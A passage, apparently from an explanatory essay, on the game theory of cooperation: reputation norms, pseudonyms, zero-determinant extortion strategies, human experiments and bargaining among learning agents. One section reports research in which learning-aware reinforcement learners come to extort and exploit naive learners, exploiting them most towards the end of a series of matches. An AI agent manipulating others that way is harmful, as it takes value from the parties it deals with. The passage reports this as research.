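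Agents in larger groups find it harder to know one another's reputations. When about ten onlookers saw each encounter, cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of a population of 20, 47 per cent of a population of 50 and 18 per cent of a population of 100.

### What a refusal does to the punisher

Suppose Bob has a bad score and Alice refuses to help him, as the strategy requires. Her own score falls, so the next donor may refuse her. Nowak and Sigmund point this out themselves.

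Let *v* be what Alice will later lose by having a lower score. She has a reason to help people with good scores only if *v* is greater than *c*, and a reason to refuse people with bad scores only if *v* is less than *c*. These conditions can't both hold. If *v* equals *c*, she has no reason to prefer either action, and so no incentive to follow the strategy. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that Leimar and Hammerstein, and Panchanathan and Boyd, showed that image scoring can't keep cooperation stable once players make errors.

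Nowak and Sigmund's longer simulations, which included mutation, never reached a stable state. In a population where everyone helps, unconditional helpers do as well as players who check scores, so their numbers can drift upwards. Defectors then spread by exploiting the unconditional helpers, until players who check scores take over again.

### The leading eight

The remedy is to record whether each refusal was justified. Contrite tit-for-tat did this for two players by tracking who was in the wrong, and a community can do it with public reputations.

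Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa worked out which rules succeed. In their model, published in 2004 and 2006, everyone is either good or bad in the eyes of the community. A norm specifies how to judge a donor, given what the donor did and the reputations of both people, and also how to act. There are 256 ways to judge and 16 ways to act, which makes 4,096 norms, or 2,080 after removing those that only swap the labels "good" and "bad". Eight of them sustain nearly full cooperation when errors are rare and resist invasion by any other. Researchers call them the leading eight, and they agree on the following:

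- Anyone who helps a good person becomes or stays good, and anyone who refuses a good person becomes or stays bad.
- A good person who refuses a bad person stays good.
- Everybody helps good people, and good people refuse bad ones.

They differ on how to judge a good person who helps a bad one, a bad person who helps a bad one, and a bad person who refuses to help a bad one. Each of these three judgements has two possible answers, which gives eight combinations.

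Refusing a bad person now does Alice no harm later, while refusing a good person damages her reputation, so she has a reason to follow the norm by helping good people and refusing bad ones. People also lose less in protecting themselves than they do in repeated play, where each of Bob's partners has to find out about him separately. With reputation, everybody knows about him once he has refused one good person.

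Under four of the eight norms, a bad person who refuses to help another bad person becomes good, so constant defectors can regain a good reputation by refusing each other. If a share *x* of the population always defects, everyone else follows the norm and nobody makes errors, a defector has a good reputation *x*/(1 + *x*) of the time. That is one time in eleven if a tenth of the population are defectors, and one time in four if a third are. Alice keeps helping them at that rate for as long as she plays.

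### How much record is enough?

Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that a community of strangers can sustain cooperation without any records of past behavior. Each player cooperates until someone defects against them, then defects against everyone from then on. In a town of 100 people who meet in random pairs, one defector sets off a chain of defection that reaches about half the town after six rounds and nearly everybody after nine, so a patient player will not defect first. Kandori's result requires that cooperating with a defector hurt the cooperator enough, since otherwise victims would prefer to keep cooperating to slow the spread. Glenn Ellison removed that condition in 1994.

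This protects Alice as well as grim trigger does, since she gets the sucker's payoff at most once. The community fares much worse, because its members punish people who did nothing wrong. Ellison found ways to let cooperation resume, which work if the population is fixed and errors are rare enough. But Friedman and Resnick (2001) note in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that if the error rate is fixed and the population grows, the players end up with no more than mutual defection gives them. Dilmé (2016), in *Helping Behavior in Large Societies*, constructs equilibria for anonymous players in which some help survives even though some people never help.

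A richer record would show Alice what her partner did in the past, but not whom he did it to. Satoru Takahashi proved in 2010 that patient players can sustain cooperation with such a record, but for general payoffs his equilibria make players exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Belief-free equilibria have the same weakness, and Heller and Mohlin showed in *Observations on Cooperation* (2018) that a small share of players committed to a fixed way of playing destabilises equilibria that depend on this indifference.

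Players have a definite reason to cooperate only if the payoffs are right. Under image scoring, a defection damages Alice's record by the same amount, *v*, whoever she defects against. She will cooperate with cooperators only if *v* is greater than T − R, and defect against defectors only if *v* is less than P − S. Both conditions can hold only if P − S is greater than T − R. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, *v* would have to be more than 2 and less than 1, which is impossible.

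Heller and Mohlin find that if P − S is greater than T − R, full cooperation can be stable even with a few committed players, and players need to see only a few of their partner's past actions. They cooperate if they see no defections and defect if they see several. If they see exactly one, some defect and others cooperate.

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, reach a similar conclusion in a different model, where players enter and leave and a record contains only its owner's actions. They consider strict equilibria in which two partners never settle for a stable outcome when another stable outcome is better for both. Depending on the payoffs, these equilibria allow either full cooperation or none, and with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 they allow none. If T were only 3.2, defecting would gain 0.2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector,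 and full cooperation would be possible. When the temptation is large, cooperation requires some players to have "supercooperator" records, with which they cooperate with everybody, including defectors, and so have no protection against exploitation.

| | What Alice can see | When cooperation can last | With a few committed defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandori, Ellison | Only her own past encounters | Patient players, population not too large for the error rate | Collapses in a large population |
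| Takahashi | Her partner's past actions | Patient players, if indifference is acceptable | Can collapse |
| Heller and Mohlin | A few of her partner's past actions | P − S greater than T − R | Lasts |
| Clark and colleagues | Her partner's past actions, recorded with errors | P − S greater than T − R, and more if the temptation is large | Lasts if they are few |

The last entry follows from a companion paper, *Indirect reciprocity with simple records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020), which uses trigger strategies that tolerate a limited number of recorded defections. Because records contain errors, some honest players eventually exceed the limit and defect from then on, so the equilibrium already includes permanent defectors.

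If the record also shows what the other player did in each encounter, the restriction on payoffs disappears. Clark and colleagues prove that such records can support any action that gives the players more than their security value. So Alice needs to know what Bob's past partners did to him, as well as what he did to them.

### When people disagree about who is good

The leading eight assume that everyone agrees about who is good. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) dropped that assumption in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*. In their simulations, 50 players each kept a private list of who was good. A bystander saw each encounter with probability 0.9 and misread it with probability 0.05. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. Each norm competed separately with unconditional helpers and constant defectors, and players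 tended to copy those with higher payoffs. The last column of the table shows the long-run share of the time players used each norm.

| Norm | Good person helps a bad one | Bad person helps a bad one | Bad person refuses a bad one | Share of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | good | good | bad | 30.0% |
| L2, consistent standing | bad | good | bad | 89.1% |
| L3, simple standing | good | good | good | 0.5% |
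| L4 | good | bad | good | 0.1% |
| L5 | bad | good | good | 0.5% |
| L6, stern judging | bad | bad | good | 0.0% |
| L7, staying | good | bad | bad | 24.4% |
| L8, judging | bad | bad | bad | 50.0% |

The four norms that almost vanished are the four that let some defectors keep a good reputation. In a population made up equally of norm-followers, unconditional helpers and defectors, followers of these norms thought well of 31 to 50 per cent of the defectors.

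L8 survived half the time only because its users came to regard everyone as bad and never helped anybody, which is secure but not cooperative. Stern judging, one of the best norms when opinions are public, fails in the opposite way. If Alice refuses to help Carol, observers who think Carol is bad approve of Alice, and observers who think Carol is good condemn her. Any disagreement about Carol thus becomes an equally sharp disagreement about Alice. Opinions eventually become random, so a stern judge helps half of all cooperators and half of all defectors.

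Consistent standing did best, but even its users didn't cooperate fully. When more than 5 per cent of observations were wrong, they helped each other less than 70 per cent of the time, because new errors occurred before old disagreements had cleared up.

In *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) simulated competition among all 2,080 social norms in their model. In a single population, cooperation stayed below 20 per cent. They describe a trade-off in which a norm has to be generous enough to survive errors among its own users but strict enough to keep out defectors. Norms that did both still lost ground to unconditional helpers, whom defectors then replaced.

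Cooperation did become nearly universal when players interacted within separate groups and only occasionally copied outsiders, the same arrangement that favoured friendly rivals. The most successful norm was L1, which always approves of helping and condemns refusing to help, except when someone with a good reputation refuses someone with a bad one. Under L1, someone who helps a person of disputed reputation keeps a good reputation with everyone, so the disagreement spreads less.

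Other repairs have had mixed results. Occasional forgiveness helps tit-for-tat recover from errors, but according to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, it helps the leading eight in only a few cases and never brings full cooperation. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* finds that graded opinions work better, because one misread action rarely turns a good reputation into a bad one. The most direct remedy is for people to share and discuss what they know. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that this may allow norms that fail under private information to sustain full cooperation. A public register would do the same, but everyone would have to trust whoever keeps it.

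### Starting again under a new name

So far Bob has had to keep the same name. Online, he can cheat somebody, register under a new name and look like any other newcomer. Friedman and Resnick worked out how much a community loses when people can do this. In their model, many players meet at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Each period a share α of the players leaves, and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

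If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by defecting for one round against anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. When each move goes wrong with a small probability ε, the average payoff is still at least 1 − 2ε. If players can change names freely, this fails, because a cheat can collect a payoff of 2 and come back as a newcomer. The community could instead stop cooperating whenever anyone defects, but then one malicious player or one mistake ends cooperation for everyone.

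The solution is to treat newcomers badly. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects with some probability *d*. Friedman and Resnick call this paying your dues. A veteran who cheats another veteran gains 1 and then has to return as a newcomer. If he next meets a veteran, he gets −1 where he would have had 1, with probability *d*. If he next meets a newcomer, he misses the chance to collect dues himself, which is worth *d*. He is still in the game next period with probability 1 − α, so the dues deter him if

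(1 − α)(2 − α)*d* ≥ 1.

If players stay for ten periods on average, *d* has to be at least 0.585. The average payoff per period is then 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better when the population is large compared with the error rate and players stay long enough. Schemes in which newcomers start with small stakes are less efficient, because small stakes reduce both players' gains, while dues give the veteran something.

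This changes who bears the loss from the first cooperative move. In repeated play, Alice loses P − S only to partners who defect. Under dues, an honest newcomer loses it about half the time and can't prevent it, but only when joining. Somebody who deals with a hundred strangers may well prefer that. Traders of cards for the game Magic have a similar custom, in which the person without an established reputation sends their cards first.

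At the lowest workable dues, with *d* at 0.585, veterans cooperate with newcomers about two times in five, so someone who wants only to do damage can exploit them by taking a fresh name each time. If veterans always defected against newcomers, nobody could gain anything from them by taking a fresh name, and the average payoff would fall only from 0.95 to 0.91.

Dues also need a detailed record, because a veteran collects them by defecting and others must be able to see that the victim was a newcomer. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) found that no strict equilibrium supports cooperation when records show only a player's own actions and players can erase their records.

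An entry fee would avoid mistreating newcomers, but a fee high enough to deter rich players from cheating can keep poor ones out. Friedman and Resnick imagine rich players who mind losing a dollar only a hundredth as much as poor players do. If players stay for ten periods, the fee must be about 111 to deter the rich, but membership is worth at most 10 to a poor player.

Their preferred solution is an identifier that each person can get only once in each community. An intermediary checks who is applying and signs the identifier without seeing it, much as one could sign a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Other members know that the holder has no second identifier of this kind, but neither they nor the intermediary know who it belongs to. Members don't cooperate with anyone who lacks one. This restores nearly full cooperation without dues, provided the intermediary issues only one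 to each person.

### Names for software agents

Software makes the problem of names worse, because an operator can start a thousand agents as easily as one and have them deal with each other. If one of these agents helps another that has a good name, the helper earns a good name under all eight norms, even though the benefit stays with the operator. So an agent's record is worth little unless somebody has checked that the agents it dealt with belonged to other people.

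Tying each name to an owner, as the single-use identifier does, gives the owner a reason not to cheat. It is less useful for predicting what the agent will do, because an operator can replace the model or its instructions and keep the old name. Alice is then in the same position as when Bob showed her one program and ran another. She would need a record for the software version as well as the owner, and each updated version would be a newcomer. Tests of reputation among current agents can leave out this problem. In the reputation condition of *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models change partners every round and the benchmark supplies each partner's history, so they never have to check whose history it is.

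## Can a secure cooperator still be extorted?

Suppose Alice and Bob play an endless match with perfect records and no mistakes, the best conditions repeated play can offer her. Alice can keep her average payoff at 1 or above against anybody. Bob can still hold her to a small part of what the two of them gain by cooperating, even if he remembers only the last round.

### Forcing a ratio

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered rules that fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run averages, whatever the other player does. They called them zero-determinant strategies, because their proof works by making a determinant, a number calculated from a grid of numbers, equal to zero. Extortionate strategies, like the one that took twice Alice's gain over mutual defection, belong to this class. In Press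 and Dyson's main example the multiple, or extortion factor, is 3. The whole strategy is the four probabilities in the fourth column:

| Last round | Bob's payoff | Alice's payoff | Chance that Bob now cooperates | Change from his last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
| Only Bob cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| Only Alice cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
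| Neither cooperated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column counts cooperating as 1 and defecting as 0. In every row, the change equals

[(Bob's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Alice's payoff − 1)] / 26.

A short proof in Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, explains why this is enough:

1. Add up the expected changes over *N* rounds. Each change begins where the previous one ended, so the sum is Bob's probability of cooperating at the end minus his probability at the start. It must lie between −1 and 1.
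2. The average change per round is therefore at most 1/*N* in size, and shrinks to zero in a long match.
3. The average of the formula shrinks to zero with it, so Bob's average gain over 1 is three times Alice's.

After 1,000 rounds, Bob's expected gain per round is within 0.026 of three times Alice's. The proof holds however Alice plays, so she can't escape by remembering more rounds than Bob or by changing her strategy quickly. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, credits Akin with proving that the control also works against players whose moves depend on more than the recent past.

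Bob can enforce other relations in the same way, as long as the four numbers he needs are valid probabilities. For example, he can set Alice's average at any value from 1 to 3. The belief-free strategy that gave an opponent 3 whatever the opponent did was a rule of this kind. Press and Dyson found that no player can set their own average, because the only solution is the degenerate rule of repeating one's own last move forever.

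### Why giving in pays

If Alice cooperates in every round, Bob stops cooperating with probability 4/26 and resumes with probability 7/26, so he defects in 4 rounds out of 11. She averages 21/11 (about 1.91), and he averages 41/11 (about 3.73). She gains 0.91 over mutual defection, and he gains 2.73.

She can't do better against this rule. Bob's average is always 2 less than three times hers, so anything that raises her payoff also raises his. Her highest possible average comes from a mixture of mutual cooperation and Bob exploiting her, and she reaches it only by cooperating in practically every round. If she always defected, both would average 1.

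The table gives the averages when Alice cooperates fully against different extortion factors. A factor of 1 means equal shares, as tit-for-tat enforces.

| Extortion factor | Alice | Bob | Rounds in which Bob defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 25% |
| 3 | 1.91 | 3.73 | 36% |
| 5 | 1.59 | 3.94 | 47% |
| 10 | 1.31 | 4.13 | 56% |

Bob's average payoff can't go above 4.33 however greedy he is, and as it approaches that limit, Alice has almost no reason left to cooperate.

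Press and Dyson also simulated an Alice who knows nothing about extortion and changes her strategy in small steps that raise her score. Against an extortion factor of 5, she ended up cooperating fully in all ten runs they show and in many more that they tried. They did not prove that this always happens. A constant defector takes the first step towards cooperation only if S + T is greater than 2P. With payoffs of 5, 4.5, 4 and 0, where tit-for-tat and CAPRI failed to protect their users, she would keep defecting.

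### Refusing

Tit-for-tat keeps the two players' average payoffs equal in the long run, and Bob's rule keeps his gain above 1 at three times Alice's. Both can be true only if neither player gains anything, so both end up with 1. The same happens if Alice plays any rival strategy, including a friendly rival. She can't finish behind Bob, but she would if she gained anything, so she avoids an unfair share by giving up the whole gain.

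Refusing lowers Alice's payoff by 0.91 a round and Bob's by 2.73. Whether it is worthwhile depends on whether Bob might change his strategy in response. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing. Bob may lower his extortion factor if he sees that Alice won't cooperate, but her refusal achieves nothing if he has "gone to lunch" and left his strategy running.

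Better information about Bob doesn't solve Alice's problem, because even if she knew his four probabilities exactly, her best response would still give her 1.91. She would do better if she had the fixed rule instead. If Bob knows that she will play tit-for-tat whatever happens, his best response is to cooperate, and both get 3.

Bob can't tell from Alice's willingness to cooperate whether she will tolerate extortion, so the terms also affect whether he should attempt it. With a factor of 3, he gains 0.73 over mutual cooperation if she gives in and loses 2 if she refuses. He should try extortion rather than offer equal shares only if he thinks the chance that she'll give in for good is above about 73 per cent.

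### Extortioners in a population

Extortion works badly among extortioners. Each holds the other's gain to a third of its own, which is possible only if both gains are zero. If a population copies successful strategies, a successful extortioner will therefore meet more and more extortioners, against whom it gains nothing.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated the evolution of extortion in the donation game used in reputation research. An extortioner earns the same as a constant defector when playing one, so extortioners can spread by chance through a population of defectors. Win-stay lose-shift players then replace them, because they earn more than extortioners in any population larger than the extortion factor plus one, which means five or more players for a factor of 3. Extortioners helped cooperation get started and then disappeared. When players could use any strategy with a one-round memory,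 selection favoured extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer, because in a very small group, lowering a rival's payoff helps a player nearly as much as raising their own.

Extortion lasted in one other case, when the two players came from separate populations, such as host animals and the microbes living in them, so that extortioners never met each other. The microbes in the simulation evolved faster than the hosts and did well at first by adapting to individual hosts, but in the long run the hosts became extortioners and took more than 90 per cent of the surplus. Because the hosts adapted slowly, they were in the same position as a player who chooses a strategy and leaves it unchanged.

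### Generous strategies

A zero-determinant strategy can also use the payoff from mutual cooperation, instead of mutual defection, as the baseline for both players' results. The user of such a generous strategy gets 3 if the other player cooperates fully, and otherwise falls further below 3 than the other player does.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013) report in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that generous strategies are the ones that survive. Populations of 100 players that started with extortionate strategies evolved generous ones. When mutants could use any strategy that remembers one round, populations spent more than a hundred times as long near the most robust generous strategies as chance would predict.

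When payoff differences have only a weak effect on who gets copied, a generous zero-determinant strategy resists replacement by every other strategy if and only if the other player's shortfall is at least (*N* + 1)/(2*N* − 1) of its user's, where *N* is the size of the population. That minimum is 51 per cent for 100 players. A strategy that sets a smaller share is more generous, but other strategies can replace it.

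A player who uses a generous strategy can be exploited in two ways. The table uses payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and ignores mistakes. "Mildly generous" means that the other player's shortfall is two thirds of the user's, and "strongly generous" means that it is one third.

| Alice's strategy | With a copy | Against a constant defector | Against a factor-3 extortioner | The extortioner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
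| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mildly generous | 3 | 0.86 | 1.29 | 1.86 |
| Strongly generous | 3 | 0.69 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Always cooperates | 3 | 0 | 1.91 | 3.73 |

The strategies that earn Alice more against the extortioner also lose her more against the defector and make extortion more profitable. But even against the strongly generous strategy, the extortioner gets 2.50, less than the 3 he would get by cooperating, so only a careless or stubborn Bob would keep extorting. Bob has a good reason to extort an unconditional cooperator, because it earns him more than 3.

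### Experiments with people

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had 60 biology students at Kiel and Hamburg each play 60 rounds against a computer program. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, in units of 10 cents. The researchers didn't tell the students how long the game would last or what kind of opponent they had. Sixteen students faced an extortioner with a factor of 3, and fourteen faced a milder one with a factor of 1.5. The other thirty each faced one of the two generous strategies in the table above. Against all four strategies, a student would earn most by always cooperating.

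| Program | Its average per round, in cents | Its average if the student always cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 19.2 | 37.3 |
| Mild extortion | 20.8 | 33.1 |
| Mild generosity | 23.5 | 30 |
| Strong generosity | 23.7 | 30 |

The extortioners outscored their human opponents, as the theory requires, but they earned less than the generous programs. Students cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds against extortioners and 67.7 per cent against generous programs. Against the generous programs, cooperation rose from 53 per cent in the first ten rounds to 76 per cent in the last ten. Against extortioners it rose only from 30.3 to 39.7 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance, and a third of these students never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

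A student who resisted the strong extortioner by cooperating 10 percentage points less often gave up 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Students who faced this program averaged about 12.8 cents a round, excluding the €10 show-up fee, when they could have earned 19.1.

More than half the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions, and the researchers interpreted the low cooperation as costly punishment. But much of it could come from students simply copying the program's last move. They cooperated 81.1 per cent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 per cent of the time otherwise. Extortioners defect more often, so someone who copies the last move will cooperate with them less, even without noticing that the division is unfair, and the effect on Bob is the same as if they were punishing unfairness.

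A longer experiment, reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, had a different result. People knew they were playing a computer and had more time to learn, and they eventually cooperated about equally with extortionate and generous programs. More than half of the extortioners finished with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. Resisting a program that will never change wastes money, so these people had less reason to resist.

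People also try extortion on each other. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, report that it succeeded only in games where extortionate strategies are part of a Nash equilibrium, and that cooperation broke down in the others. Having more power also helps people extort. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 of the 29 players in the stronger position under one treatment extorted their partners. These extortioners earned 27.1 cents on average, compared with 22.1 for the other 16, and the extortioners' partners got 16.1 cents instead of 22.1.

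### Games that change from round to round

Most real dealings don't repeat the same game with the same payoffs. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) extends payoff control to stochastic games, in which the situation changes over time and may depend on the players' moves. It proves that a condition on pairs of neighbouring rounds is sufficient for one player to enforce a linear relation between the two players' payoffs over the whole game. In the simplest case, the player's next move cancels out, on average, the effect of the other player's last one. If the changing game doesn't allow this correction at once, the strategy can carry it forward through several rounds.

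They turned this condition into a learning method. A neural network plays against a series of random opponents and adjusts itself to violate the condition less. The researchers call the trained network an enforcer, and they mostly trained it to aim for equal payoffs. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it learned a strategy very like tit-for-tat after 100 opponents. An opponent can then increase their own payoff only by raising both players' payoffs.

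The enforcer also did well in less familiar games. In one, players could cooperate mildly, which gave each 2 if both did so, or fully, which required a larger sacrifice and gave each only 1.5. The enforcer made mild cooperation the best choice for a selfish opponent without being told which outcome was efficient. Another game had a single Prisoner's Dilemma round followed by several rounds with no payoffs. Average payoffs rose when the enforcer played this game against a selfish learner, but in some runs the learner failed to find the cooperative outcome even though the enforcer had made it the most profitable one.

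McAvoy and colleagues chose equal payoffs over extortion partly because two extortioners end up defecting. An equal split counts as fair here only because the games give both players the same opportunities overall. A player who enforces equal payoffs also depends on the opponent's self-interest, because it can prevent a spiteful opponent from getting ahead but not from keeping both payoffs low. The example games are small enough to plot every pair of payoffs an opponent could reach, and the researchers say that larger games will bring new difficulties.

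### Learning to extort

An agent can extort without being programmed to. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) studies two kinds of reinforcement learner. A naive learner improves its play as if the other player's behaviour were fixed. A learning-aware agent sees many matches in a row and trains on its total reward over all of them, so it can profit from changing how the other player learns.

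In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, learning-aware agents came to extort naive ones, even when they began by always defecting. Their strategies were similar to Press and Dyson's. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, both became cooperative, since neither could gain by extorting an opponent that wouldn't give in.

Learning-aware agents trained only with each other from the start stayed in mutual defection, but a group that also included naive learners reached cooperation. The naive learners gave the learning-aware agents a reason to stop defecting and begin extorting, and playing other learning-aware agents gave them a reason to move from extortion to cooperation. The result held for larger neural networks that were not told which kind of opponent they faced. They inferred it from the opponent's play, cooperated with their own kind and extorted naive learners. In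 a series of matches against a naive learner, they defected little at first, while it was still adapting, and exploited it towards the end.

An earlier algorithm, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), can lead to cooperation or extortion, depending on how many of the opponent's learning steps it simulates when choosing its own play. Two LOLA agents cooperate when they simulate a few steps, but when they simulate many, each tries to extort the other and both do badly. A new naive learner that meets one of these many-step agents accepts unfair terms.

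Meulemans and colleagues also tested a simplified, two-player version of CleanUp, a game in which players collect apples that grow faster when somebody cleans a nearby river. Learning-aware agents got naive ones to do more of the cleaning. The naive agents still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by older methods, because the river was less polluted and there were more apples to share.

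## Why does bargaining bring the conflict back?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, everybody agrees on what cooperating means. Even a player facing an extortioner can point to a payoff of 3 each as the obvious deal. But many interactions have several efficient outcomes, where neither player can do better without the other doing worse, and the players rank these outcomes differently. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls such a game a bargaining problem. An agent that wants to cooperate still has to choose which efficient outcome to aim for, and others can exploit the way it chooses.

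### One game, several fair answers

Their example is a lopsided version of the couple choosing a film. Alice and Bob each pick a concert and get a payoff only if they pick the same one.

| | Bob picks Bach | Bob picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Alice picks Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Alice picks Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the higher total payoff, 5 against 4. Stravinsky gives both players the same payoff, and the worse-off player gets more than under Bach. If they toss a coin that both can see, they average 3 and 1.5, which gives the highest product of the two payoffs, the standard John Nash proposed in 1950. Choosing by total, by equality or by product is impartial, since swapping the players would not change which outcome is chosen. When agents follow different impartial rules, Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement.

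Impartiality rules out some outcomes. If the choice were between payoffs of 15 and 10 and payoffs of 1 and 11, no impartial rule would pick 1 and 11. If the two concerts gave 3, 2 and 2, 3, every impartial rule would recommend tossing the coin. In the lopsided game, impartiality doesn't settle the dispute, and neither does bargaining theory. Stastny and colleagues compare four standard rules on five desirable properties, and none has all five. Nash's rule, for example, can leave a player worse off after the available payoffs improve, while the rule of equal gains depends on the units in which each player's payoff is measured.

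The players' security values don't help them choose between the concerts either. Alice can guarantee herself an expected payoff of 4/3 by picking Bach with probability 1/3, and Bob can guarantee himself 2/3 by picking it with probability 2/3. Both players get more than their guaranteed amounts if they go to either concert together.

### Insisting and giving way

Suppose each player sends an agent that either insists on its owner's favourite concert or accepts either one. Two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on Bach or Stravinsky.

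| | Bob's agent insists | Bob's agent is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent insists | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Alice's agent is flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

The choice between being flexible and being stubborn is a game of Chicken. A flexible agent always gets more than its security value, but against a stubborn counterpart it always ends up at the concert the counterpart prefers. A stubborn agent never accepts what its owner considers an unfair share, but two stubborn agents both get nothing. Insisting is better than being flexible only if the other agent is flexible with a probability above two thirds. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent insists a third of the time, so both get nothing in one encounter out of nine, and their average payoffs are 2.67 and 1.33.

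Stastny and colleagues found the same pattern in trained agents. They used LOLA, the learning method that takes the opponent's learning into account, and a variant of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which punishes detected defections. The variant used a chosen fairness rule to define cooperation. They compared agents trained together (self-play) with agents from separate training runs (cross-play), and scored each pair by whichever of the fairness rules under study gave it the highest score.

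In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game, separately trained agents generally cooperated. In a repeated version of the concert game and a lopsided coin game, they scored slightly lower than agents trained together when both followed the same fairness rule, and much lower when they followed different ones. LOLA has no explicit fairness rule, but different runs settled on different concerts, so agents from different runs clashed. In the lopsided coin game, the tit-for-tat agents also mistook some moves that served an impartial rule for defection and punished their opponents for them.

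The researchers then gave the agent a set of acceptable rules. If its opponent seems to be following a different rule, the agent redraws its own from the set, and it punishes only what it still regards as defection. These are the scores in the lopsided coin game, where 1 is the best possible:

| First player accepts | Second accepts highest total only | Second accepts low inequality only | Second accepts either |
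|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Low inequality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Only one of the two mismatched pairings collapsed, presumably the one in which each player's rule favoured that player. Letting agents accept either rule largely fixed this, but the scores don't show which player conceded. An agent that accepts either rule follows the low-inequality rule whenever its opponent accepts only that one.

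Stastny and colleagues call this the exploitability-robustness tradeoff, and better training can't remove it. Suppose Alice plays her part of a Bach equilibrium and Bob plays his part of a Stravinsky equilibrium. Alice can't earn more than 2 against Bob's strategy, because otherwise she would have had a reason to leave the Stravinsky equilibrium. For the same reason, Bob can't earn more than 1 against hers. Together they get at most 3, even if they can talk to each other, while either concert would have given them at least 4. A strategy that does better than this against opponents with other norms is no longer part of an equilibrium, so somebody can gain by exploiting it.

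### Refusing often enough

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposes a middle course between insisting on a fair deal and giving way. An agent accepts an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would have under the fair one.

Yudkowsky imagines a Prisoner's Dilemma over four rounds, between agents that can read each other's code. Cooperating throughout gives 12 each, and defecting throughout gives 8 each. Alice thinks 12 each is fair. If Bob proposes to defect once while she always cooperates, she would get 9 and he would get 14. She should refuse, because otherwise everyone who reads her code will propose the same. Now suppose Bob sincerely believes that 11 for her and 13 for him is fair. She refuses that too, but she can accept 10 for her and 11 for him. Bob then gets less than the 12 he would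 have had under her terms, so he gains nothing by claiming more. Yudkowsky proposes that each agent prepare a series of such deals, each a little worse for both sides, and expects the two series to meet somewhere.

Random refusal achieves the same thing when the deal can't shrink. Suppose Alice and Bob have 10 units to divide, both get nothing if they disagree, and Alice thinks 5 each is fair. Bob offers her 4 and keeps 6. If she accepts with a probability just under 5/6, he averages just under 5, so he would do better by offering an equal split. In general, if he keeps *k* units, she accepts with a probability just under 5/*k*.

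| Bob keeps | Alice accepts with probability | Bob averages | Alice averages | Units lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 5 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |

Alice can't get less than her security value, which is zero here, and Bob can't profit from being greedy. But if he is greedy anyway, she bears the whole loss.

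The rule wastes value even when nobody is being greedy. Suppose Bob honestly thinks he deserves 6 because he did more of the work, and he uses the same rule as Alice. If he makes the offer, Alice averages about 3.33 and Bob about 5, because roughly one deal in six fails. If Alice offers 5 each, Bob thinks she deserves only 4, so he accepts just under four times in five, and both average about 4. They disagree over one unit, but they lose an average of about 1.67 units in the first case and 2 in the second.

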